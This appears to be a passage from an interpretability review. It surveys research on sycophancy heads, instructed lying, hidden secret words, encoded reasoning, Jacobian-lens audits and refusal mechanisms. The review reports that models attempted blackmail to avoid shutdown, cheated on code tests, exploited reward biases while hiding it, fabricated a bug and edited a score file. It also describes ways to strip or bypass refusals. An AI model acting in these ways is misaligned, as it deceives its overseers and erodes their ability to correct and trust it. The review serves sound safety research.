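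When the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative, only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed a wrong answer, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some heads made the model less likely to change its answer when the user named an alternative, but more likely to change it when the user expressed only doubt. The outputs of several of these heads encoded the original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress this answer, allowing another to replace it. That fits the patching results, but an output can encode an answer without suppressing it. Ablating these heads during pushback would help test the inference.

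#### Steering the heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each head's activations to distinguish cases where the model gave up a correct answer from cases where it did not. They then steered the most informative heads, rather than ablating them, by shifting their activations along the classifier's direction, away from the sycophantic cases.

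Classifiers trained on the whole residual stream and on MLP outputs were also very accurate, at 99.6% and 97.3% in Gemma, but steering those activations did little to prevent reversals. For questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the pushback.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
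|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Trained direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Trained direction in the MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The effect in Llama is substantial, though a random direction also reduced reversals by 9 points. The effect in Gemma may be mostly noise. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that reversals fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90.

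Gemma's accuracy after the pushback rose by 11 points, from 42.6% to 53.6%, but little of this gain came from fewer switches from right to wrong answers. Based on the published figures, the share of all questions on which Gemma made such a switch fell from about 21.3% to 18.9%, while the share on which it switched from wrong to right rose from about 11.5% to 17.7%. In Llama, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer switches from right to wrong.

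Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 most informative heads in Gemma attended more to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology than the 32 least informative heads did. They measured attention while the model was writing the apology and the second answer, so some of these heads may be continuing an apology that had already begun.

#### Pinpoint tuning

An earlier repair attempt, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did use ablation. The Llama-2 and Mistral chat models it studied were extremely prone to this failure. After the user questioned its answers, Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed 81.11% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

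One study compared a challenge such as "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" with a version in which the user said "I do think that is true". It used path patching to find attention heads that made the reply more likely to begin with "Apologies" than with "Yes". About 4% of heads had a notable effect. Replacing these heads' outputs, a few heads at a time, with their average outputs on the "I do think that is true" prompts reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

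Pinpoint tuning fine-tunes the heads, rather than deleting them, so that the model keeps its correct answers, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning and did less damage to arithmetic, coding and other abilities.

This result suggests that the heads were a good place to intervene, but they may control whether the model apologises more than whether it changes its answer. The two rates for Llama-2-13B show that it often apologised but kept its answer. A search that compared the scores of the original and revised answers would target the factual error more directly.

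### Forms of sycophancy with and without their own heads

*Gotta Catch them all* tests whether agreement always depends on the same attention heads. The study gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations, such as a manager seeking approval for a misleading report, and told it to play one of four characters: someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters to win approval, someone who avoids conflict, or a more independent character who served as the baseline.

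The residual stream distinguished all the characters from layer 14, the earliest layer tested, but their logit-lens predictions were nearly identical until about layer 23. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap, but there is less evidence here that the early information matters. At layer 18, removing the directions that distinguished the characters had almost no effect on the output. The effect was largest at layer 22 for the warm character and layer 26 for the conflict-avoidant one. Even there, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions, it was at most 6.3% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

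The study then zeroed each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered next-token predictions. For 26 heads, this divergence was at least 1.5 times as large for the warm character as for the average of the other two. No head was similarly selective for flattery or conflict avoidance. The study concludes that warmth has dedicated heads, while the other two forms use shared ones.

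Another explanation is that predictions for the warm character are easier to disturb. The study gives detailed results for six heads in layer 22, and removing any one of them affected the warm character most, including a head that the study describes as general. Dividing each result by the character's average sensitivity to ablation would help separate these explanations. The effects were also small, since zeroing the ten most important heads together produced only 4.4% of the disruption from zeroing a whole layer.

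#### Heads that seem interchangeable

The study also removed heads in pairs. Removing heads 22.10 and 22.11 together caused a divergence of 0.004, although their separate effects added up to 0.019. Pairing head 18.5 with 22.9 or 22.3 produced similar patterns. The study describes 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as backups that can substitute for one another.

Removing both heads disrupted the model less than removing 22.11 alone, which caused a divergence of 0.011. The two heads therefore seem more likely to push the prediction in opposite directions than to back each other up, so that removing one partly cancels the effect of removing the other. Backup would normally make the joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

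The study describes other pairs as cooperating because their joint effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. For heads 22.9 and 22.3, the joint divergence was 0.032, while the separate divergences summed to 0.018. This excess doesn't require cooperation either, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose removing either of two heads shifts the logits the same way and causes a divergence of 0.01. Removing both doubles the shift and raises the divergence to about 0.04, twice the sum, even if neither head's output depends on the other. Measuring the change in a logit difference would avoid this problem.

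#### A head that only ablation revealed

Head 30.7 did not stand out on any of the study's six measures of where each head attends and how strong its output is. Yet zeroing it disrupted the warm character's predictions 2.34 times as much as it disrupted the other two characters' predictions on average. A search based only on attention patterns would have missed it. Conversely, head 26.12's attention changed more than any other head's when the model played a sycophantic character, but removing the head hardly affected the output.

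The study calls head 30.7 the most specific to sycophancy because zeroing its output was 13 to 23 times as disruptive as replacing it with an average. That ratio instead implies that the head's typical output, which mean ablation keeps, accounts for most of its effect. Whether that output is specific to sycophancy depends on which prompts supplied the average.

### Models, prompts or methods

The best evidence about why results differ comes from comparisons within a single study. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts and procedures for three models, so the wider spread of opinion heads in Mistral and Gemma is probably due to differences between the models. They also kept the model and method the same when they compared prompts that proposed an answer with prompts that asked "Are you sure?", so the change in heads is probably due to the prompt. They found the same change in Mistral.

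Wang and colleagues place the effect of the user's opinion in late layers, while Chen and colleagues trace it to about layer 12. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MMLU questions, and their logit lens results agree, so the difference comes from their methods. Because Wang and colleagues patched only at the end of the network, they could not have located an earlier cause.

*Gotta Catch them all* and Chen et al. both studied Gemma-2-9B-it, but their results are hard to compare. An instruction to play an agreeable character may affect the model differently from a user's opinion that it hasn't been told to accept. The persona study also tested only a seventh of the model's 672 heads and measured changes in the next token, not whether the model agreed. It therefore can't rule out that some of the untested heads are dedicated to flattery or conflict avoidance.

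Both repair studies found that steering or retraining a small share of heads could make a model less likely to give in to a challenge. They used different models and chose heads in different ways, and neither compared its heads with those that carry a user's explicit opinion. If Chen and colleagues are right that "Are you sure?" and "I believe the answer is (B)" involve largely different heads, a repair developed for the first prompt could leave a model just as likely to agree with the second.

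## Lying on instruction and withholding knowledge

When a model gives in to a user's doubts, it is often unclear whether it still has the right answer available. An explicit instruction to lie gives researchers a cleaner case. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, and told it to lie or deceive the user. They define two rates:

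P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), when the prompt only asks the question

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth), when the prompt also tells the model to lie

P(truth) is the total probability of all the correct answers. If "Canberra" has a probability of 95% when the model is asked plainly and 3% when it is told to lie, the two rates, calculated as 1 − P(truth), are 5% and 97%. The gap between them distinguishes lying from ordinary error, but only for questions the model usually gets right.

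### Candidate lies before the answer begins

A fixed sequence of template tokens separates the user's question from a chat model's answer, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. These tokens have no content of their own, and each is easy to predict from the one before. Huan and colleagues applied the logit lens at all of them.

At the question mark, late layers favoured "Canberra" with an entropy of about 2. Two tokens later, the leading candidates were "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with an entropy of about 6. In the last layer, both positions switched to predicting the next template token. At the final position, the model predicted "Melbourne", which became its answer. Huan and colleagues call this sequence rehearsing the lie.

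The early answers were less definite than the word "rehearsal" suggests. An entropy of 6 is equivalent to an even choice among 64 tokens if measured in bits, or about 400 if measured in nats, so no city had much of a lead. New York, one of the cities that appeared, isn't in Australia, so the model may have been favouring city names in general at that point. Answers also appeared early at these tokens when the model was telling the truth, so only the content of the early answers was specific to lying.

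### Disabling MLPs and attention links

Huan and colleagues tested whether the template tokens matter by zeroing MLP outputs and blocking attention on 200 prompts. They disabled five neighbouring layers at a time, except in the last test, where they disabled one.

| What they disabled | Layers where lying suffered most |
|---|---|
| MLPs at the template tokens | 1–15 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | About 10 |
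| Attention from the template tokens to words such as "lie" | About 11–12 |
| All attention at the final position | About 13 |

They conclude that the template tokens serve as a scratchpad. Heads bring the subject and the instruction to these tokens, MLPs combine them, and the final position reads the result around layer 13.

Another language model gave each answer a "liar score": 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. (The appendix describes a slightly different scale.) An ablation would lower the average from 9 to 3 if it turned every convincing lie into gibberish, or if it made the model truthful on two-thirds of the questions. Huan and colleagues therefore checked separately whether zeroing the MLPs made the model tell the truth, and it did.

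The MLP result only partly fits the scratchpad account. Zeroing the MLPs around layer 2 caused the largest drop, but the study estimates that the subject and the instruction reach the template tokens well after those layers, so these MLPs can't be combining the two. They may instead prepare the template tokens for later heads, in which case zeroing the MLPs disrupts what those heads do.

The test at the final position is also too broad to show where the information came from, because it blocks attention to the question as well as to the template tokens. In a more specific replication on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Huan and colleagues blocked only the links from the final position to the template tokens. This again impaired lying, mostly when the links were blocked in somewhat later layers than in Llama.

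Disabling the same parts hardly affected truthful answers, so Huan and colleagues concluded that the scratchpad is unique to lying. But a model may still answer an easy question truthfully when almost any intermediate step is disabled. A fairer comparison would be a harder task that also combines an instruction with a subject, such as naming the country's second-largest city.

### Twelve heads out of 1,024

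Huan and colleagues next zeroed individual heads in layers 13 and 15 and found that only a few of the 64 had much effect, notably 13.23 and 15.8. They then used greedy ablation to search the whole model for the heads whose removal reduced lying most. Choosing 12 heads this way takes 12,222 tests.

The questions in this search had a hallucination rate below 10% and a lying rate above 90%. Removing 12 heads brought the lying rate down to about the hallucination rate. The lying rate is a stricter measure than the liar score, because gibberish doesn't raise the probability of the correct answer. The ablated model must have given the correct token a probability of around 90% despite the instruction to lie.

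That is a large effect for 1.2% of the heads, but Huan and colleagues don't describe testing this curve on held-out questions or running a matched control with 12 other heads. In an example outside the short-answer setting, the intact model was told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, and it described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, the model described him as the founder of Amazon despite the same instruction.

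They also tried steering, because removing heads gives no control over how much the model lies. Adding an honesty direction in layers 10 to 15 raised the rate of honest answers under an instruction to lie from 20% to 60%. At the same strength, accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the sycophancy studies, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. They don't report MMLU accuracy after removing the 12 heads, so the effect of removal on general performance is unknown.

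### The earlier search in Llama-2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had already traced instructed lying to a small set of heads, using patching instead of ablation. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, with a system prompt that told it either to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version had judged correctly with more than 85% confidence.

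Random answers to these questions would be right about half the time. With the best lying prompts, the model was right less than 5% of the time, so it must have used the truth of each statement to choose the opposite answer. Lying prompts also biased the first token, because the model tended to put filler words before "True" but not before "False". Starting the model's reply with words such as "The statement is definitely" largely removed this bias.

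Campbell and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read a statement's truth from each head's output. In early and middle layers, many classifiers trained on honest runs were also up to 90% accurate on lying runs. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10%. A classifier that is consistently wrong still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed, which suggests that something flips between honest and lying runs around layers 19 to 23.

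Patching also implicated these five layers. Copying their attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 token positions, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, Campbell and colleagues patched all the heads in the five layers except one, leaving out each head in turn. Accuracy on 50 statements fell when any one of 46 heads was left out. A single changed answer, or two percentage points, was enough to select a head.

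The selected heads nevertheless worked well on other data. Patching only these 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts from 4.4% to 83.0%, which was higher than when all the heads in the five layers were patched. The effect carried over to other topics and prompts but varied widely. With the original lying prompt, accuracy reached 72.1% on statements about companies but only 40.2% on inventions, where the honest model scored 81.1%.

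The results by position fit Huan and colleagues' finding that much of the computation happens before the final token. Patching the 46 heads raised accuracy on scientific facts to only 8.8% at the last position alone, but to 35.2% over the last 10 positions and 70.4% over the last 15. Given the length of the prepared reply, the extra positions probably include the template tokens at the boundary between the user's message and the answer.

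Direct logit attribution would have identified layers 45 to 75, which contributed most of the direct difference between "True" and "False". Attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly, so the heads in layers 19 to 23 must act through later components. Like the opinion heads in sycophancy, they act several layers before the answer becomes readable.

Patching in the reverse direction had less consistent effects. Copying the 46 heads' outputs from a lying run into an honest one cut accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5% with the original lying prompt. With a prompt asking for answers "in a deceptive manner", accuracy fell only to 71.1%, although the lying model scored 8.2%. For that prompt, patching the heads was much better at restoring honesty than at producing lies, which implies that other components help keep honest answers correct.

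### Lying or following an instruction

Both studies show that a few heads can determine whether a model follows an instruction to lie, but neither establishes that those heads are dedicated to lying. Ablating a head that carries instructions of any kind about which answer to give would have the same effect, because the model would return to its default answer, which is the truth.

Some evidence counts against the broadest version of this explanation, in which the 12 heads carry instructions in general. Huan and colleagues' short prompts also asked for a one-word answer. Removing the heads should then have weakened that request too, and the model would often have begun a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is". In that case, the correct answer could not have had a probability of around 90% as the first token. The ablated model therefore probably still followed the format instruction.

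The heads could still help the model follow instructions about content. An instruction to name an Australian city that isn't the capital has the same good answers as an instruction to lie about the capital, but involves no deception. If removing the 12 heads makes the model say "Canberra" there too, the heads probably help it avoid an obvious answer, as in Rana's experiments with forbidden words.

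Campbell and colleagues tried a prompt that could have served as a similar control. It told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies or deception. The model mostly did not follow it. With one version of the prompt, it still answered 81.1% of the scientific questions correctly, so patching had little inversion to undo. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the flip after layer 19 represents truth, intent, the answer tokens or something harder to name.

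### Models trained to hide a word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge that, unlike an instruction to lie, doesn't appear in the prompt. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it, even if the user guesses correctly. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

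The logit lens often revealed the word anyway. In one example, the probability of "smile" peaked in layers 30 to 37 of 42, typically at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next. To automate this, Cywiński and colleagues averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the model's response, excluded words the model had written, and guessed the highest-scoring tokens. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split an activation into many features.

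The table compares these methods with black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The middle column gives the percentage of models for which the method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Found in ten attempts (%) | Correct per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15 | 2 |
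| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 | 57.5 |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top word | 35 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 35 |

The logit lens did better than direct questions, adversarial prompts and starting the model's reply before any hints, but clearly worse than a second model that just read the hints. Its best score, 75%, is slightly above the 70% for starting the reply after some hints, but the lens was allowed five guesses per attempt and the other method only one. With one guess each, the lens scored 35% and the other method 70%. Cywiński and colleagues argue that guessing from hints won't generalise to a model concealing an aim, which is reasonable, since such a model has no task that requires it to give clues.

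### Secret instructions and a user's gender

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues), a second 2025 paper, tests more kinds of secret. It uses new Taboo models, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows instructions encoded in Base64 without revealing them, and Gemma models that tailor their advice to a user of a particular gender while denying that they know the user's gender. A smaller language model acts as an auditor and tries to guess each secret.

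On ordinary requests, the auditor succeeded more often in most settings when it was given the lens's top words along with the conversation. Top words from the model before secret training didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the training rather than from plausible guesses in the lens's output.

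When the models were asked directly about the secret, by contrast, black-box methods that started the reply with words such as "My secret is", or had the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. In both settings, the lens improved on the bare conversation but did less well than these methods. On the Taboo models, nearly every method failed, including the lens. Starting the reply worked better when the prompt also asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English token.

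Cywiński and colleagues attribute the lens's weakness to the fact that a model needs its secret word to write a good hint but can output "I can't tell you" without retrieving it. If the activations at the refusal's token positions don't contain the secret, a better lens won't help. An auditor using the lens should therefore give the model a task that depends on the hidden knowledge, instead of asking for it.

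Starting the reply also requires access that an outside auditor may not have. But any auditor who can read activations can normally start the reply too, so it is a natural test to run before the logit lens.

Another approach compares logits to find what fine-tuning changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) applied this to a Taboo model whose word was "smile" and recovered related words, including "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs". These words narrow the search even though the model has learned to suppress "smile" itself.

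### Reasoning written in code

A model could also hide information by writing its reasoning in a code. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tests whether the logit lens can recover the meaning from activations alone. For each encoded word, the study measured the probability that the lens gave to the original English word. English was readable in intermediate layers even though the model's output was encoded.

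The study then automated the process by collecting activations over a whole encoded transcript, decoding them with the lens, and using a language model to paraphrase the resulting words into readable text. It describes the reconstructions as surprisingly effective at recovering the full reasoning.

This is a favourable case for the lens. If the model forms an English word and then encodes it, the word must be present near the position where the code appears, whereas a refusing Taboo model may never retrieve its secret. A model that had developed a shorthand whose symbols did not stand for English words would be harder to read. Paraphrasing is also risky because the language model doing it can fill gaps with whatever reasoning the question makes likely. Giving that language model the question with words decoded from an unrelated transcript would show how much reasoning it adds.

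### Safety audits with the Jacobian lens

The largest set of audits comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. For each chosen word, the experimenters delete the part of the residual stream that lies along the word's Jacobian lens direction, rather than ablating attention heads. They do this at every token position and in layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. This removes the signal regardless of which heads or MLPs wrote it, so the results don't identify the components responsible.

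#### A fictional blackmail opportunity

In one audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

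To test whether recognising the fiction affected behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of the 180 runs (7%).

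This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. That was not the only reason, since in most of the other runs it still declined on ethical grounds. The comparison is with the intact model, and removing 28 equally active directions for unrelated words would show whether general disruption causes some of the bad behaviour. Some of the tokens, such as "testing" and "experiment", also have uses beyond recognising fiction.

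#### Two models with implanted aims

Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on tests of its code, first from synthetic documents and then from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. When they gave this model ordinary requests for code and started its reply with the word "I", the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "fraud". It showed essentially none of these in a baseline model. Later safety training weakened the signal but didn't remove it.

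The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One of these supposed biases was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens on recipe requests, on questions about the model itself, and even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the baseline. The ordinary logit lens, applied to the misaligned model at the same positions, showed neither word.

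The Jacobian lens had a clear advantage here, but the result doesn't measure how easily an auditor would discover the aim, because the experimenters knew which two words to count. Most of the other top tokens were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have passed over "bias".

#### Removing words for honesty

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues ablated words about honesty instead of deception. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when a user interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without any interruption, asking it to summarise an agent's progress from transcripts in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one.

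The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the lens readings. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so the ablation doesn't make every model more dishonest.

The ablation reversed less of the gain on a second test, in which a system prompt secretly instructed the model to mislead users. Ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of its effect on this test was evidently not specific to what training had added.

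#### A separate ablation of heads

One experiment in the same work did remove attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to rank heads by how faithfully they copy Jacobian lens directions from one token position to another, then zeroed the top 1% in the middle layers. The model's rate of reporting a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Zeroing random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

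The selected heads therefore help carry such content to where the model can report it. This test didn't involve blackmail, cheating or a hidden aim, so it doesn't show that these heads cause any of them.

### Readable words and intentions

The Jacobian lens shows words that a model is disposed to say. The model might be disposed to say a word because it intends something, because it is describing what it has read, or because its training linked the word to the context. Several of the audits illustrate these differences.

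In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" accurately describes what the emails provide, and the intact model never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The lens showed "hiding" before the wrong output had arrived, when the model had nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private.

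Telling a model not to think about something can also make the word for it readable. When the experimenters told a model not to think about a particular thing while it copied a sentence, the word for that thing usually appeared in the readings.

In the model that cheated on code tests, "fake" and "secretly" were already common after training on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for cheating. The words could reflect a disposition to cheat that the documents created, or only the documents' subject matter. Removing the directions for those words and measuring whether the model cheats less would help distinguish the two explanations.

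Evidence of a belief or an intention would be stronger if a word could be read from the model's representations and those representations affected behaviour in a way that fits the word's meaning. The words for fiction come closest, because removing their representations made the model say less often that it was being tested and act more as if the threat were real. The experiment still supports only the modest claim that these representations help the model treat the scenario as a test.

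### Planted secrets and secrets from ordinary training

Planting a secret in a model lets researchers score a method against a known answer, but narrow training can make the secret unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to the secrets, which left traces in the activations and made the lens and similar tools unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They then mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. The first Taboo paper describes no such mixing, so its results for the lens may also be too high.

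Even the improved models learned their secrets in one round of fine-tuning, whereas commercial models go through several stages of training. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets arising during those stages could be more widely distributed and harder to extract. The implanted aims in the Jacobian lens audits have the same limitation, although one of those models had gone through reinforcement learning on production coding tasks, which is closer to how a real problem might develop.

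Audits of models without an implanted aim avoid this problem but usually lack a known answer. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as it changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another, it edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". Both transcripts contained the misconduct, so these cases show that relevant words can appear in the lens alongside it, sometimes slightly before the text. They don't show how often the same words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong, which an auditor would need to know before using them to flag transcripts.

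A reading without suspicious words also doesn't rule out a hidden aim. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations that their lens reads.

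## Failures to refuse harmful requests

When a chat model answers a dangerous question, it may have failed to detect the danger, or detected it and still not refused. The reply alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers look inside the model for separate signs of harmfulness and refusal. Much of this work measures a direction in the residual stream, sometimes alongside a lens method or attention-head ablation.

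### The refusal direction

An experimenter can find a "refusal direction" by averaging the residual stream over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing this direction from chat models' activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

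A single direction does not imply a single responsible component, because dozens of heads and MLP layers could each write a little along it.

Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining requests that three chat models had handled wrongly. At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the last template token before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests. Harmless requests that a model refused showed the reverse pattern.

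Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the models more likely to answer "Yes", but steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals.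 With the safety direction removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were not about safety.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found closer agreement, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between their directions for unanswerable and unsafe questions. They matched the prompts for topic and wording, which removes irrelevant differences, but they also reported the layer where the similarity was highest. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A weak signal along one refusal direction is therefore evidence that something related to refusal has changed, but the model may still have another way to refuse.

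### Hazardous questions with and without options

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked why models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions that they refuse in open form. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and prepared a version of each question without the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each open question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times.

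According to the published counts, Llama refused in about 10% of these runs and Qwen in 1.3%. Because refusals were uncommon, the main analysis covers the questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten runs. When these questions came with answer options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, Llama almost never refused, and its accuracy was about the same as on questions it had never refused.

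Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves and uses the same knowledge that it refuses to give when asked an open-ended question. The accuracy figures only partly support this, because picking the right option from four takes less knowledge than producing the answer unaided.

#### What the lens shows

A tuned lens, trained separately for each format, tracked the predictions at the final position across layers. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter in Llama jumped at layers 15 to 18 of 32, whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. The probability of "I", the usual first word of Llama's refusals, stayed near zero at every layer. On the open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose further for questions that Llama usually refused. Qwen showed the same contrast between formats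 at later layers.

The flat curve for "I" is weaker evidence than it looks. In the multiple-choice format, the model's final output is nearly always an option letter, so a tuned lens trained only on such prompts could learn to give "I" a low probability regardless of the activations. Applying one lens to both formats would be a fairer comparison.

The jump in the letter's probability isn't specific to hazardous questions either. In their study of user opinions, Chen and colleagues found that answers to ordinary science questions became readable from layer 17 in the same model.

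#### What the refusal direction shows

The refusal direction gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the logit lens. The table shows the average cosine similarity between Llama's activations and this direction at layer 11, where Epifantsev and colleagues found the clearest signal.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
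| The same questions with options | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign prompts | 0.03 |

The cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction is roughly three times higher for open questions than for their multiple-choice versions. The paper's abstract describes this as the multiple-choice activations being roughly three times further from the direction, but the angles are about 83 degrees for the open questions and 88 degrees for the multiple-choice versions. The difference is clearer on a scale from the benign prompts to the harmful ones, where the open questions lie about 27% of the way along and the multiple-choice versions only about 2%.

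The refusal signal is already low at layer 11, several layers before the letter becomes readable. This gap is a problem for the proposed explanation that the model selects an answer before refusal, which is slower, can build up. The model may have begun selecting an answer by layer 11 in a form that the lens misses. Or something earlier, such as processing the letter-only instruction, may both weaken the refusal signal and start the model selecting a letter.

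Epifantsev and colleagues tested the instruction to reply with only a letter separately from the answer options. When Llama saw the options without this instruction, "I" still had a probability of about 0.34 to 0.52 on the questions it usually refused. With the instruction, the probability was about 0.05. Three wordings gave similar results, and it made no clear difference whether the instruction came from the system or the user. Most of the effect therefore comes from the instruction, and the options alone don't remove the tendency to refuse.

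### Removing the heads that promote a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. They scored Llama's attention heads by their direct contribution to the combined logits of A, B, C and D, then removed the ten highest-scoring heads. They tested the model on held-out questions that it usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple-choice.

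The average probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the average probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Removing ten random heads from the same layers left both probabilities near their original values, so the effect depends on the choice of heads.

The paper overstates this result when it describes a collapse of the correct letter's probability that lets refusal re-emerge. The correct letter remains about 13 times as likely as "I", and even if every "I" began a refusal, the model would refuse only about one question in twenty. Leaving out the letter-only instruction raises the probability of "I" seven- to tenfold.

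The change is larger on the logit scale, where the letter's lead over "I" falls from about 4.6 to 2.6, estimated from the average probabilities. But this may have little to do with refusal, because the experimenters selected heads that raise the letters' logits, and removing them should make every other token more likely.

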